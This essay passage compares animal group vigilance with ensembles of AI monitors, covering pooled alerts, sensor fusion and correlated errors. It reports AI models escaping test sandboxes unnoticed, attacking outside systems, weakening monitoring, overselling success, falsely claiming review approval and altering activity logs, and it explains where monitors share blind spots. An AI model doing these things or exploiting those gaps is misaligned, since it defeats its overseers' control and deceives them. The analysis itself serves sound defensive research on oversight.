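| 50 | 4% | 89.5% | 11% | 99.8% |

Each animal watches less in a larger group whether it is selfish or cooperative, so the group-size effect alone is not evidence of free-riding. Free-riding is visible in the group's total vigilance. With these numbers, a selfish group never notices more than 90% of threats, however large it grows, because its members reduce their own watching almost as fast as new members join.

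In these figures, each animal faces the same threat whatever the size of its group. If dilution cut that threat to a tenth in a group of ten, a selfish animal would gain nothing by watching, and the group would notice no threats. A cooperative group of ten would still notice 87.7% of threats. Imperfect warnings would give real animals another reason to watch.

The results for rams suggest a third explanation, that the animals copy one another. Without copying, a ram grazes for longer than it watches, so most of its companions are usually grazing. Copying them makes it graze even more, and the effect grows with group size. This requires neither an assessment of risk nor free-riding. If the rams had simply felt safer in larger groups, their tendency to look up without copying should have fallen as groups grew, but Michelena and Deneubourg found no sign of this.

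### Many eyes or a few sentinels

Pilgrim and colleagues used the same model to work out when a group should share the watching and when it should post a sentinel. The model assumes perfect warnings, a benefit that levels off, and identical group members. In the basic version, the better choice depends only on how an animal's losses from watching grow as it watches more.

Suppose a group needs ten units of vigilance. If an animal's loss from watching is the square of its vigilance, ten animals that supply one unit each lose 10 in total, while a single sentinel that supplies all ten loses 100. Sharing is much better here because each extra unit an animal supplies adds more loss than the one before. If the loss is instead the square root of vigilance, the ten animals still lose 10 but the sentinel loses only about 3.2. A meerkat that climbs a mound to keep watch is roughly in this second situation.

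Selfish animals end up with the same two patterns. When each extra bit of watching is a greater burden than the last, the animal that watches most gains most from cutting back, so its companions take over some of the work until all watch equally. When each extra bit is a smaller burden than the last, the animal already on the mound can do more watching with the least added burden, so it does more and the others stop. Simulated groups of 16 animals behaved as predicted, and cooperative groups always did at least as well as selfish ones.

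In real animals, extra watching may add a large burden at some levels of vigilance and little at others. An animal on the ground can glance around with little effort, but if it needs to watch more than a certain amount, it does better to climb to a lookout. In this version of the model, groups share the watching when the threat is low and switch to sentinels when it is high. This fits field reports that sentinels are more common where predators are more dangerous, although researchers can also see animals on lookouts more easily.

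Free riders could undermine a sentinel system if genes fix how much each animal watches. An animal born never to stand guard would get the full benefit without doing any of the work, so animals like it would become more common. Pilgrim and colleagues think this matters less in practice because animals adjust to one another. A meerkat can follow a flexible rule, such as standing guard when it is well fed and no other meerkat is on guard.

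The case for many eyes is also weaker if animals synchronise their watching. The model adds up the vigilance of all members, which overstates the benefit when they watch at the same time. A pair of scrub jays can lose some of the advantage of having two in this way, which cannot happen with a lone sentinel.

### Cheap monitors and strong monitors

The model describes animals, so extending this result to AI monitors is an inference. An operator that pays for all its monitors is like a cooperative group in that it wants the cheapest way to reach a given level of detection. If each improvement to a single monitor requires a much more expensive model, many cheap monitors are the better choice. But if most of the expense goes to reading an agent's long record before judging a step, one strong monitor that reads it once may be better than ten weak ones that must each read it. An operator could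 also follow the switching groups, using cheap monitors for routine work and a strong one for the most dangerous actions.

The case for many monitors depends on each one catching some problems that others miss, which they won't do if the underlying AI models make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are harder to prevent than copying. Monitors that can read one another's verdicts might follow them, as the hens seemed to follow each other, so an operator should collect each monitor's verdict before showing that monitor any others.

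## When does adding AI monitors improve detection?

Hundreds of mollies may see the same heron, but when an operator gives every AI agent its own monitor, only one monitor watches each agent. If one of ten agents starts copying customer records to an outside address, only that agent's monitor can notice. With the rates in the running example, the chance of catching the theft is 30%, and it stays at 30% if the operator runs a thousand agents with a thousand monitors.

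### Ten agents, three layouts

The operator could instead put several monitors on each agent. Two would catch 51% of bad acts and ten would catch 97.2%, if their errors are independent, but putting ten on each of ten agents takes a hundred monitors. To use fewer, the operator could keep one monitor per agent and send all the alerts to a shared pool, so that an alert about one agent can stop the others too.

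Pooling monitors helps when the same threat reaches many agents. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a web page telling any AI agent that reads it to send its files elsewhere, and all ten agents might visit that page. Pooling doesn't help detect the theft of the customer records, because the other nine monitors never saw it. The table assumes the operator acts on any single alert.

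| Layout for ten agents | Monitors needed | Chance of catching a bad act by one agent | Agents stopped, on average, when one threat reaches all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor per agent | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Ten monitors on each agent | 100 | 97.2% | 9.7 |
| One monitor per agent, with pooled alerts | 10 | 30% | 9.7 |

Ten monitors that pool their alerts do as well against a shared threat as a hundred that don't. The advantage grows if the agents meet the threat one after another. Suppose a thousand agents open the malicious page in turn and each one obeys it. Monitors that don't pool alerts would miss about 700. With pooling, the first alert stops every agent that hasn't yet opened the page, and on average only two or three get through before it. This is the closest an AI system gets to a shoal's many-eyes effect, and it depends on the alert arriving before the other agents act.

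An operator with only ten monitors could double up on some agents and leave others unwatched. Two monitors on each of five agents catch 51% of the bad acts by those five and none by the rest. That beats an even spread only if the five agents commit more than about 59% of the bad acts. Doubling up may make sense for agents that handle money or passwords, where a bad act also does more harm. It is a poor choice if the operator is only guessing which agents are risky.

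### When one alert stops every agent

Pooling also spreads the effect of false alarms. If each of the ten agents does something harmless, at least one monitor raises a false alarm 9.6% of the time, and the pooled rule then stops all ten agents instead of one. Requiring alarms from two monitors cuts this rate to 0.43%. But when each monitor watches a different agent, a single misbehaving agent can meet that quorum only if another monitor raises a false alarm.

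| Agents that the threat reaches | Chance that at least one of their monitors reports it | Chance that the pool holds two or more alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 51% | 12% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 85.1% |

If only one agent misbehaves, the pool can reach two alerts only if an unrelated false alarm also occurs. A quorum of two therefore cuts the chance of detecting the misbehavior from 30% to under 3%. An operator that pools its alerts should still act on single alerts locally, for example by pausing the agent concerned, and require a quorum only for decisions that affect every agent.

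In a large pool, a shared threat also has to raise enough alerts to stand out from false alarms. A thousand monitors that each check one harmless event will produce about ten false alarms on average, and 20 or more only about 0.3% of the time. An operator who treats 20 or more alerts as a sign of a shared threat will detect a threat that reaches 50 of the thousand agents about 87% of the time, but one that reaches ten less than 4% of the time.

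Real problems are much easier to tell from false alarms when monitors include some detail in their alerts. Three alerts from a thousand monitors could easily all be false alarms, but they are stronger evidence of a real problem if they all name the same web page, because false alarms would rarely agree on the page by chance.

### Weighing reports by their reliability

Engineers worked on this problem long before there were AI agents. For example, several radars or other sensors observe the same patch of sky, and each sends a short report to a centre, which decides whether an aircraft is there. The field is called decentralised detection because each sensor processes its own data into a preliminary result before the centre combines them.

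Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, worked out how the centre should combine yes-or-no reports. Let *P* be the base rate of threats, and let monitor *i* have detection rate *dᵢ* and false alarm rate *fᵢ*. The centre starts with

ln(P / (1 − P))

For each monitor that raises an alert, it adds

ln(dᵢ / fᵢ)

For each monitor that stays quiet, it adds

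ln((1 − dᵢ) / (1 − fᵢ))

which is negative for any monitor better than chance. The total is the logarithm of the odds that the threat is real. If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the centre should act when the total is above zero. If a miss is worse, it should act at a lower total.

Suppose three monitors of different quality check the same command.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Added if it raises an alert | Added if it stays quiet |
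|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strong model | 80% | 0.1% | +6.68 | −1.61 |
| A monitor from the running example | 30% | 1% | +3.40 | −0.35 |
| A jumpy rule-based program | 60% | 20% | +1.10 | −0.69 |

If threats are one event in a thousand, the starting value is −6.91. When only the strong model raises an alert, the total is −1.27, or a 22% chance that the threat is real. When only the other two raise alerts, the total is −4.02, or a 1.8% chance. A majority vote would ignore the single alert and act on the pair, even though the single alert is more likely to indicate a real threat. In this example, acting on the strong model's lone alert is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 3.5 times as harmful as a false alarm, while acting on the other two models' alerts requires a miss to be about 55 times as harmful.

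If all the monitors are equally good, their alerts carry the same weight and the rule counts them, as a quorum rule does. It gives no weight to a monitor that is as likely to flag a harmless event as a threat.

Using this rule requires knowing each monitor's error rates, and rare false alarms are especially hard to measure. If the strong model raises one false alarm in a test of 1,000 harmless commands, its true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.56%. Its alert would be worth more than +10 at the low end of that range and +4.96 at the high end, instead of +6.68. The rule also assumes that the monitors err independently, so it counts two monitors with the same weakness as two pieces of evidence when they may amount to little more than one.

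### What a yes-or-no alert leaves out

A monitor that sends only "alert" or "no alert" leaves out how close the decision was. If nine monitors each rate a command as only slightly suspicious, they all send "no alert", and the centre cannot detect that their combined suspicion would have been high.

We can estimate the loss by assuming that each monitor in the running example gives every event a suspicion score, and that the scores follow a bell curve for harmless events and the same curve shifted upwards for threats. If a monitor reports 1% of harmless events and 30% of threats, its threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average, and the average for threats is 1.80 standard deviations above the harmless average. The table compares three ways of using ten such monitors on the same event.

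| What each monitor sends | When the centre acts | Threats detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alert, at its usual threshold | Two alerts | 85.1% | 0.43% |
| An alert, at a much lower threshold | Six alerts | 97.7% | 0.41% |
| Its full score | The scores add up to enough | 99.9% | 0.43% |

Sending the full scores nearly eliminates the misses without adding any false alarms. Lowering each monitor's threshold achieves most of this improvement without sending scores. With the lower threshold, each monitor reports 82% of threats but also 18% of harmless events, which is too many false alarms to be useful on its own. In a group of ten with a quorum of six, it performs much better than the cautious version.

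*Detection with Distributed Sensors* (Tenney and Sandell, 1981) showed that the best threshold for a sensor in a team depends on the other sensors' thresholds, so engineers can't tune each one separately. An operator that adjusts each of ten monitors to have a tolerable false-alarm rate by itself may be discarding much of the evidence they pick up. Real scores may not follow bell curves, and when an AI model rates two commands "70% suspicious", they may not be equally likely to be harmful. An operator should therefore check the scores against known cases before adding them up.

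### Attacks spread over many networks

Computer security provides the closest tested example of pooled alerts. Suppose a network raises an alarm when one outside address tries 20 passwords in an hour. An attacker who tries one password on each of a thousand networks stays far below the limit on each, but the thousand attempts would be obvious in a shared list. Researchers call this kind of report sharing collaborative intrusion detection.

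Katti, Krishnamurthy and Katabi (2005), in *Collaborating Against Common Enemies*, measured how much different networks could gain by sharing information about attackers. They analysed logs from 1,700 intrusion detection systems, programs that watch a network for signs of attack. About 20% of the attacking addresses attacked more than one network, and those addresses caused more than 40% of alerts. They attacked different networks within a few minutes of each other, so occasionally exchanging lists of bad addresses would have been too slow.

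The 1,700 systems also fell into small groups of four to six members that shared many attackers, and membership stayed the same over time. Systems in different groups had almost no attackers in common. Sharing alerts within a group therefore gave nearly the same benefit as sharing them with everyone, with far less traffic.

This is good evidence that separate watchers often face the same attacker without detecting the overlap. It is weaker evidence about thinly spread attacks, because the logs contained only events that had already set off an alert somewhere. An attacker with many addresses can also avoid being matched. A similar method should work against AI monitors, because an attacker can reword a malicious instruction for each agent.

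If AI agents fall into similar groups, an operator might get most of the benefit by pooling alerts among agents that read the same sources or use the same tools. Nobody seems to have measured whether agents form such groups.

### Pooling records as well as alerts

Pooling alerts doesn't help with problems that never trigger one. At the help desk described earlier, agents passed a customer round in a loop, but nothing in any single monitoring system's data warranted an alert. To catch the loop, the operator would have to pool the agents' full records.

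Research on systems of several language-model agents has moved toward detectors that use activity from the whole system. *G-Safeguard* (2025) represents the agents' messages as a network, with a link wherever one agent writes to another, and trains a different kind of AI model to find agents that look abnormal given what their neighbours are sending. It then cuts links to contain the problem. In tests with malicious instructions planted in the agents' input, this recovered more than 40% of the performance lost to the attack. *LumiMAS* is another such detector.

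Reading everything together makes it harder to say where a problem started. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) assembled failure logs from 127 such systems and asked AI models to find the agent and the step responsible. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%. Models have improved a great deal since, so these figures are probably out of date. But the task is hard for any model because an early mistake may look harmless until another agent builds on it.

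### How AI companies watch their own agents

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors, often built from a developer's own internal models, as the main oversight of the agents that AI companies use internally. It proposes that independent evaluators work inside the companies and test specific claims, including that monitors cover every place where the company uses agents, that they would detect an agent running without authorisation, and that they are trustworthy. A company with excellent monitors can still fail on coverage, since ten monitors on one agent won't detect anything done by another agent that the company forgot to connect.

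Outsiders have had few ways to check such claims. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing three measures, including one of how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and says the company plans to have outside evaluators monitor the figures.

Companies also combine different kinds of safeguard. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes automated monitoring that reads records afterwards from measures that can block an action, such as classifiers, reviews of proposed code changes and sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a model can reach). A blocking monitor has to judge one command while the agent waits, so it can consult few other monitors. A monitor that reads records later can compare thousands of agents, but harm may already have occurred by then.

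A case from 2026 shows how long detection can take. In four cybersecurity tests, a configuration mistake gave Anthropic's models access to the open internet, although the company had told them they were in a simulation without it. One model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and another attacked outside systems. Anthropic had to scan about 481 million transcripts to find the four cases, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet*. One of them happened in January, and the company did not discover it until August.

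At that base rate, most alerts from even an extremely good monitor are false. A false alarm rate of 1% would produce 4.8 million false alarms in 481 million transcripts. Even at a rate of one in a million, investigators would have to check 481 false alarms to find four real cases. However, all four cases involved tests from the same outside partner. Once investigators know of one such case, they can check the partner's other tests first, but they need a shared record of who built each test.

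Most unwanted behaviour is less dramatic. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four types:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

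The company says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. A lone monitor could reasonably let a shortened link pass, for example. If many agents used the same trick, that would suggest they had all found a way round the limit, and pooling the monitors' observations could reveal this.

How common such acts are depends on which sessions are studied. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) of Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, used an AI model to judge 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The model flagged agents that weakened the monitoring or review of their work without permission, and rated a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. It found severe cases in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from a public collection, but in 0.0% of 3,671 sessions from Transluce's own staff. For agents that oversold their success, the rates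 were 1.8% and 0.1%.

At a base rate of 1.9% per session, a monitor with the running example's rates would raise fewer than two false alarms for every true one, though the base rate per command would be far lower. The judge's mistakes also matter, because the Transluce team tried particularly hard to avoid false positives among the severe cases and may have missed some as a result.

Some agents in the public sessions falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work. A pool that relies on agents to report their monitors' decisions is therefore easy to fool, so each monitor should report to the centre directly.

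### An agent that assesses itself

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an extra monitor that is unusually cheap to run, which Anthropic uses to find people who misuse its models. After each reply, a short instruction prompts the model to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved and how urgently a person should look at it, with a one-sentence reason. The model has already processed the conversation, so no second model has to read it from the beginning. This removes the main expense that would otherwise favour one strong monitor over many weak ones.

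On the model Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so they don't count harm that both missed. At these rates, if one conversation in a thousand were harmful, there would be about 13 false alarms for every harmful conversation flagged.

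Self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. This result matters more for the many-eyes question, because a new monitor is valuable for what the existing ones miss. However, Zhang and colleagues were assessing conversations with customers, and an agent trying to hide something would be a poor judge of its own behavior.

### How far monitors can be relied on

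A monitor's detection rate, treated as fixed so far, depends on how much the agent reveals. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models before their release, explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it plans them. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

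One such property is the need to write reasoning down. Without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests solved only problems that would take about six minutes. These figures come from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

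AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. A newer model, whose developer AISI did not name, did so in 32%.

AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards switched off and told it to escape. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs and escaped unnoticed in 45% of the rest, or about 16% of all runs. The other 55% of attempts include both failures and escapes that the monitor caught, so the 45% figure is not the monitor's miss rate. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

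OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that useful written reasoning will keep declining. As models get better at predicting text, they can do more reasoning without writing it down, and some kinds of training make them better at controlling what they write. OpenAI calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would perform.

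Adding more monitors that read the same record can't fix this. If only 60% of bad acts leave any sign in the record, those monitors can detect at most 60%, however many there are and however accurate they are. Adding a monitor with access to different evidence helps. In one AISI test, a configuration mistake made a model's task impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the system that was testing it, which set off an ordinary security alert. AISI also used an AI monitor to look for cheating. Its researchers revised that monitor several times to reduce false positives and checked it against cheating that people had found by hand. They still treat its counts as a minimum because it may have missed some cases.

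Agents may also behave differently when they suspect that somebody is watching. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once they knew about a monitor. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents had tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents were still open about this in their written reasoning, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with that reasoning. An operator can prevent agents from altering records by storing them where the agents can't change them, which protects every monitor that reads those records.

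## How much do shared errors take away from extra AI monitors?

Ten monitors that each notice 30% of threats together catch 97.2% only if their misses are independent. AI models' misses may not be independent, because many models learn from overlapping text and go through similar training. A command that looks harmless to one may therefore look harmless to the others. Monitors have correlated errors when they make mistakes on the same cases more often than chance would produce.

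The harm from shared errors depends on how the operator uses the monitors. If the operator averages their suspicion scores, correlated errors limit how precise the average can become. If the operator acts on alarms, the main danger is a shared blind spot, a kind of threat that every monitor misses. Averaging and alarms need separate models because a correlation that describes one well can badly misrepresent the other.

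### Averaging scores

Suppose every monitor gives each command a suspicion score, and each score is off by some random amount. If the errors are independent, some scores are too high and others too low, so averaging the scores partly cancels the errors. If the monitors tend to be wrong in the same direction, averaging more scores doesn't remove the error they share.

Let σ² be the variance of one monitor's error, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two monitors. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always move together. The average of *n* scores then has an error variance of

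σ² · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For independent monitors this is just σ²/n. The effective number of monitors is the number of independent monitors that would be as informative as the correlated set, and comparing the two variances gives

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits this formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives the same number for votes, since a vote count is also a sum. Kilpatrick gives a similar kind of figure for sulphur mollies, and estimates that they respond as if about 13.5 independent detectors were at work.

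| Monitors | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.3 | Worth at ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.3, ten monitors are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and no number of monitors is equivalent to more than 3.3. In the earlier example with bell-curve scores, adding up the scores of ten independent monitors caught 99.9% of threats with a false alarm rate of 0.43%. With a correlation of 0.3 between their scores, ten monitors catch only about 63% at that false alarm rate, and even a thousand would catch only about 75%.

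### A threat that every monitor misses

Now suppose the operator acts on any single alarm, and all ten monitors miss the same 20% of bad acts, perhaps because those acts leave no sign in the record that the monitors read. Each monitor independently catches 37.5% of the other 80%. Its average detection rate is still 30%, so testing one monitor by itself would reveal nothing unusual. Together, the ten catch

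0.8 × (1 − 0.625^10) = 79%

of bad acts, instead of 97%. Adding more monitors of the same kind can never raise this above 80%.

A shoal could have the same problem. Arriving Amazon kingfishers never set off repeated waves among the sulphur mollies. If the fish failed to recognise the bird, a larger shoal of the same fish would not have helped.

No voting rule can exceed the ceiling either. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that any method of choosing among several models' answers is wrong whenever all the models are wrong, so the method's accuracy can't exceed 100% minus the rate at which they all fail together.

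*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a mathematical paper, separates the same two problems. If monitors measure only how often an agent acts, adding more of them can't detect an agent that acts at a normal rate on the wrong targets. Monitors that share a source of error can still detect a problem, but slowly. In the paper's example, a fifth monitor that reads the same log as the other four adds almost nothing.

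### The same correlation with and without a blind spot

In the blind-spot example, 51.25% of bad acts get past both monitors, compared with 49% if their misses were independent. The difference is 2.25 percentage points. It would be 21 points if the monitors were identical, so the correlation between their misses is 2.25/21, or about 0.11. An operator might find such a low number reassuring.

We can compare this with a group that has the same 30% detection rate and 0.11 correlation, but no blind spot. Here some bad acts are harder to notice than others, but the difficulty varies smoothly, so each monitor has at least a small chance of catching any act.

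| Monitors | Independent misses | Correlation of 0.11, no blind spot | Correlation of 0.11, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 49% | 49% |
| 5 | 83% | 76% | 72% |
| 10 | 97% | 90% | 79% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 80% |

Pairs of monitors perform the same in both correlated groups, but with a hundred monitors, one group misses 0.1% of bad acts and the other misses 20%. When two monitors both miss an act, they may have been unlucky, and another monitor might catch it, or the act may be one that none of them can detect. Pairwise correlation doesn't distinguish these cases. Chen proves that for three or more models, the error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail together.

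For the same reason, the effective number from the averaging model shouldn't go into the many-eyes formula. At a correlation of 0.11, ten monitors are equivalent to about 5.1 independent ones, and putting that number into the formula would give a catch rate of 84% of bad acts. The same calculation for a very large group gives 96%, well above the real ceiling of 80%.

Monitors can share false alarms as well as misses. Suppose half of each monitor's 1% false alarm rate comes from harmless events that alarm all ten monitors at once, and the other half is independent. An operator that acts on any alert would be interrupted on 5.4% of harmless events, compared with 9.6% if all false alarms were independent, because the shared ones overlap. But a quorum becomes much less useful. Requiring three alerts would cut the false alarm rate to 0.011% if the monitors erred independently, but only to about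 0.5% here, because the shared false alarms set off all ten.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

The largest set of measurements comes from multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, Stanford's leaderboard. When two models both got a Hugging Face question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

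Models from the same company agreed more on their mistakes, as did models of similar size or with the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers allowed for these similarities. One possible reason is that better models make fewer careless mistakes, so more of their errors are on questions with an especially tempting wrong answer. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. An operator therefore can't always tell from the developers' names how independent two models are.

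Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each picked one of 20 language models at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some firms would have picked the same model, but that explains little of the gap. Twenty random picks produce about 13 different models on average, and 13 unrelated rankings would leave out only 2–3% of applicants. The result looks much like a shared blind spot, although some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

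Shared mistakes also affect how a model judges another model's work. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both usually right. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. The basic formula is

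(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models were in fact both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their score would be 0.5, halfway between independence and complete overlap. The researchers' full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the judged models' actual accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although on the multiple-choice version the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A monitor may therefore be too lenient towards an agent built on a similar model. The researchers also found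 that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

### Nine judges worth two

In 2026, Kohli applied the effective number to panels of AI judges. He gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by Kish's formula the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges.

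All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if errors were independent. Voting brought almost no benefit, since the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%.

Some of these "errors" are debatable, because the hundred people often disagreed. But even on the items where at least 80% of them agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent judges. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more similar. Kohli estimates that ten human judges would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones on tasks of this kind, so people also share errors, but less than the models do.

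Two other studies report even higher correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, whereas correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, found a correlation of 0.96 between three models' calls on US stocks, which made them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. These figures probably exaggerate how similarly the models think. If three forecasters reasonably give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, all three are wrong together even though none of them reasoned badly. In Zhang's study, the models' calls were nearly always "buy", so they were nearly always wrong together when a stock fell. A monitor's task is different because the bad act has already happened or is about to, and there may be evidence of it to find.

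### Questions that every model gets wrong

The rate at which all monitors fail together is more useful than their average correlation for judging a set of monitors. Chen measured this rate for 67 models from 21 providers, including many of the leading models of mid-2026. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics questions, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair predicted only 2.3%. Its predictions were correct for pairs by construction, but the underestimate grew with larger groups, as the blind-spot model predicts.

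With only 17 shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be between 3.0% and 8.1%. An error in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model. But the pattern also appeared in programming, where automatic tests marked the work. All 18 models failed the same 5 of 63 hard problems.

How often every model fails depends heavily on the form of the question. In a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, there was none that every model got wrong. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, there were ten that every model got wrong. When dozens of models take a multiple-choice test, at least one will often pick the right option by luck. A monitor is less likely to catch a harmful command by luck, because it must raise very few false alarms. If it can't tell which commands are harmful and flags 1% of all commands at random, it will catch only 1%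 of the harmful ones.

### From exam questions to monitors

Nearly all of these measurements come from models answering questions, so they are only indirect evidence about monitors. Agreement on wrong answers, for example, has no direct equivalent for monitors that only decide whether to raise an alert, because any two that are both wrong about a command must have given the same verdict. The operator needs to know how often both are wrong, which the 42% and 60% figures don't measure.

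Error correlations can also combine misses and false alarms in one figure. If one command in a thousand is harmful, almost all the commands in an ordinary sample are harmless, so the correlation mainly reflects whether monitors raise false alarms on the same harmless commands. Two monitors could have unrelated false alarms and still miss exactly the same attacks. An operator has to measure the correlation separately on harmful commands, and may have few examples of them.

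Exam questions also contain everything needed to answer them, but the record a monitor reads may leave out the crucial fact. Even perfect monitors would all fail if they relied on that record. However, monitors can use tools, follow different instructions and read different records, so their errors could be more independent than those the same models make in an exam.

The most serious difference is that an attacker can choose which bad acts the monitors face. In the blind-spot example, the monitors can't detect a fifth of bad acts. If attackers learn which acts those are and use them half the time, the same ten monitors will catch just under 50% of bad acts. Testing on a random sample of exam questions can't reveal this risk.

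*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) provides closer evidence, from faults that researchers deliberately introduced into AI agents' work. Monitors that tracked an agent's behaviour and monitors that looked for statistical oddities shared a blind spot for corrupted data that left the agent's behaviour unchanged. Together they caught 74% of faults that changed behaviour but only 27% of faults in content. The faults were not designed to deceive anyone, so an attacker who knew about the blind spot could probably evade detection more often.

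### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers encountered shared errors decades ago. In the late 1970s, some proposed making critical software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the output most versions agreed on. If three versions each failed once in a thousand runs, and their failures were independent, two or more would fail together only about three times in a million.

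*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked separately but used the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million randomly generated cases.

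Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

The shared faults identified in the first analysis all appeared at both universities, so sharing a classroom did not explain the overlap. The specification didn't seem to be at fault either. Some parts of a problem are easy to get wrong. For example, a program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring an angle. The points are on a line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of those cases. Ordinary testing may also remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. The same could happen to AI monitors if their developers all tune them on the same tests.

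No more than eight programs ever failed together, so a majority vote among all 27 would still have been right on every one of the million cases. The experiment showed that assuming independence overstates the benefit of extra versions, but not that they have no benefit. It also tested versions of only one small program, as the researchers emphasized. Supporters of multi-version programming criticized the study, and the researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with multiple versions again because AI has made programs much cheaper to write.

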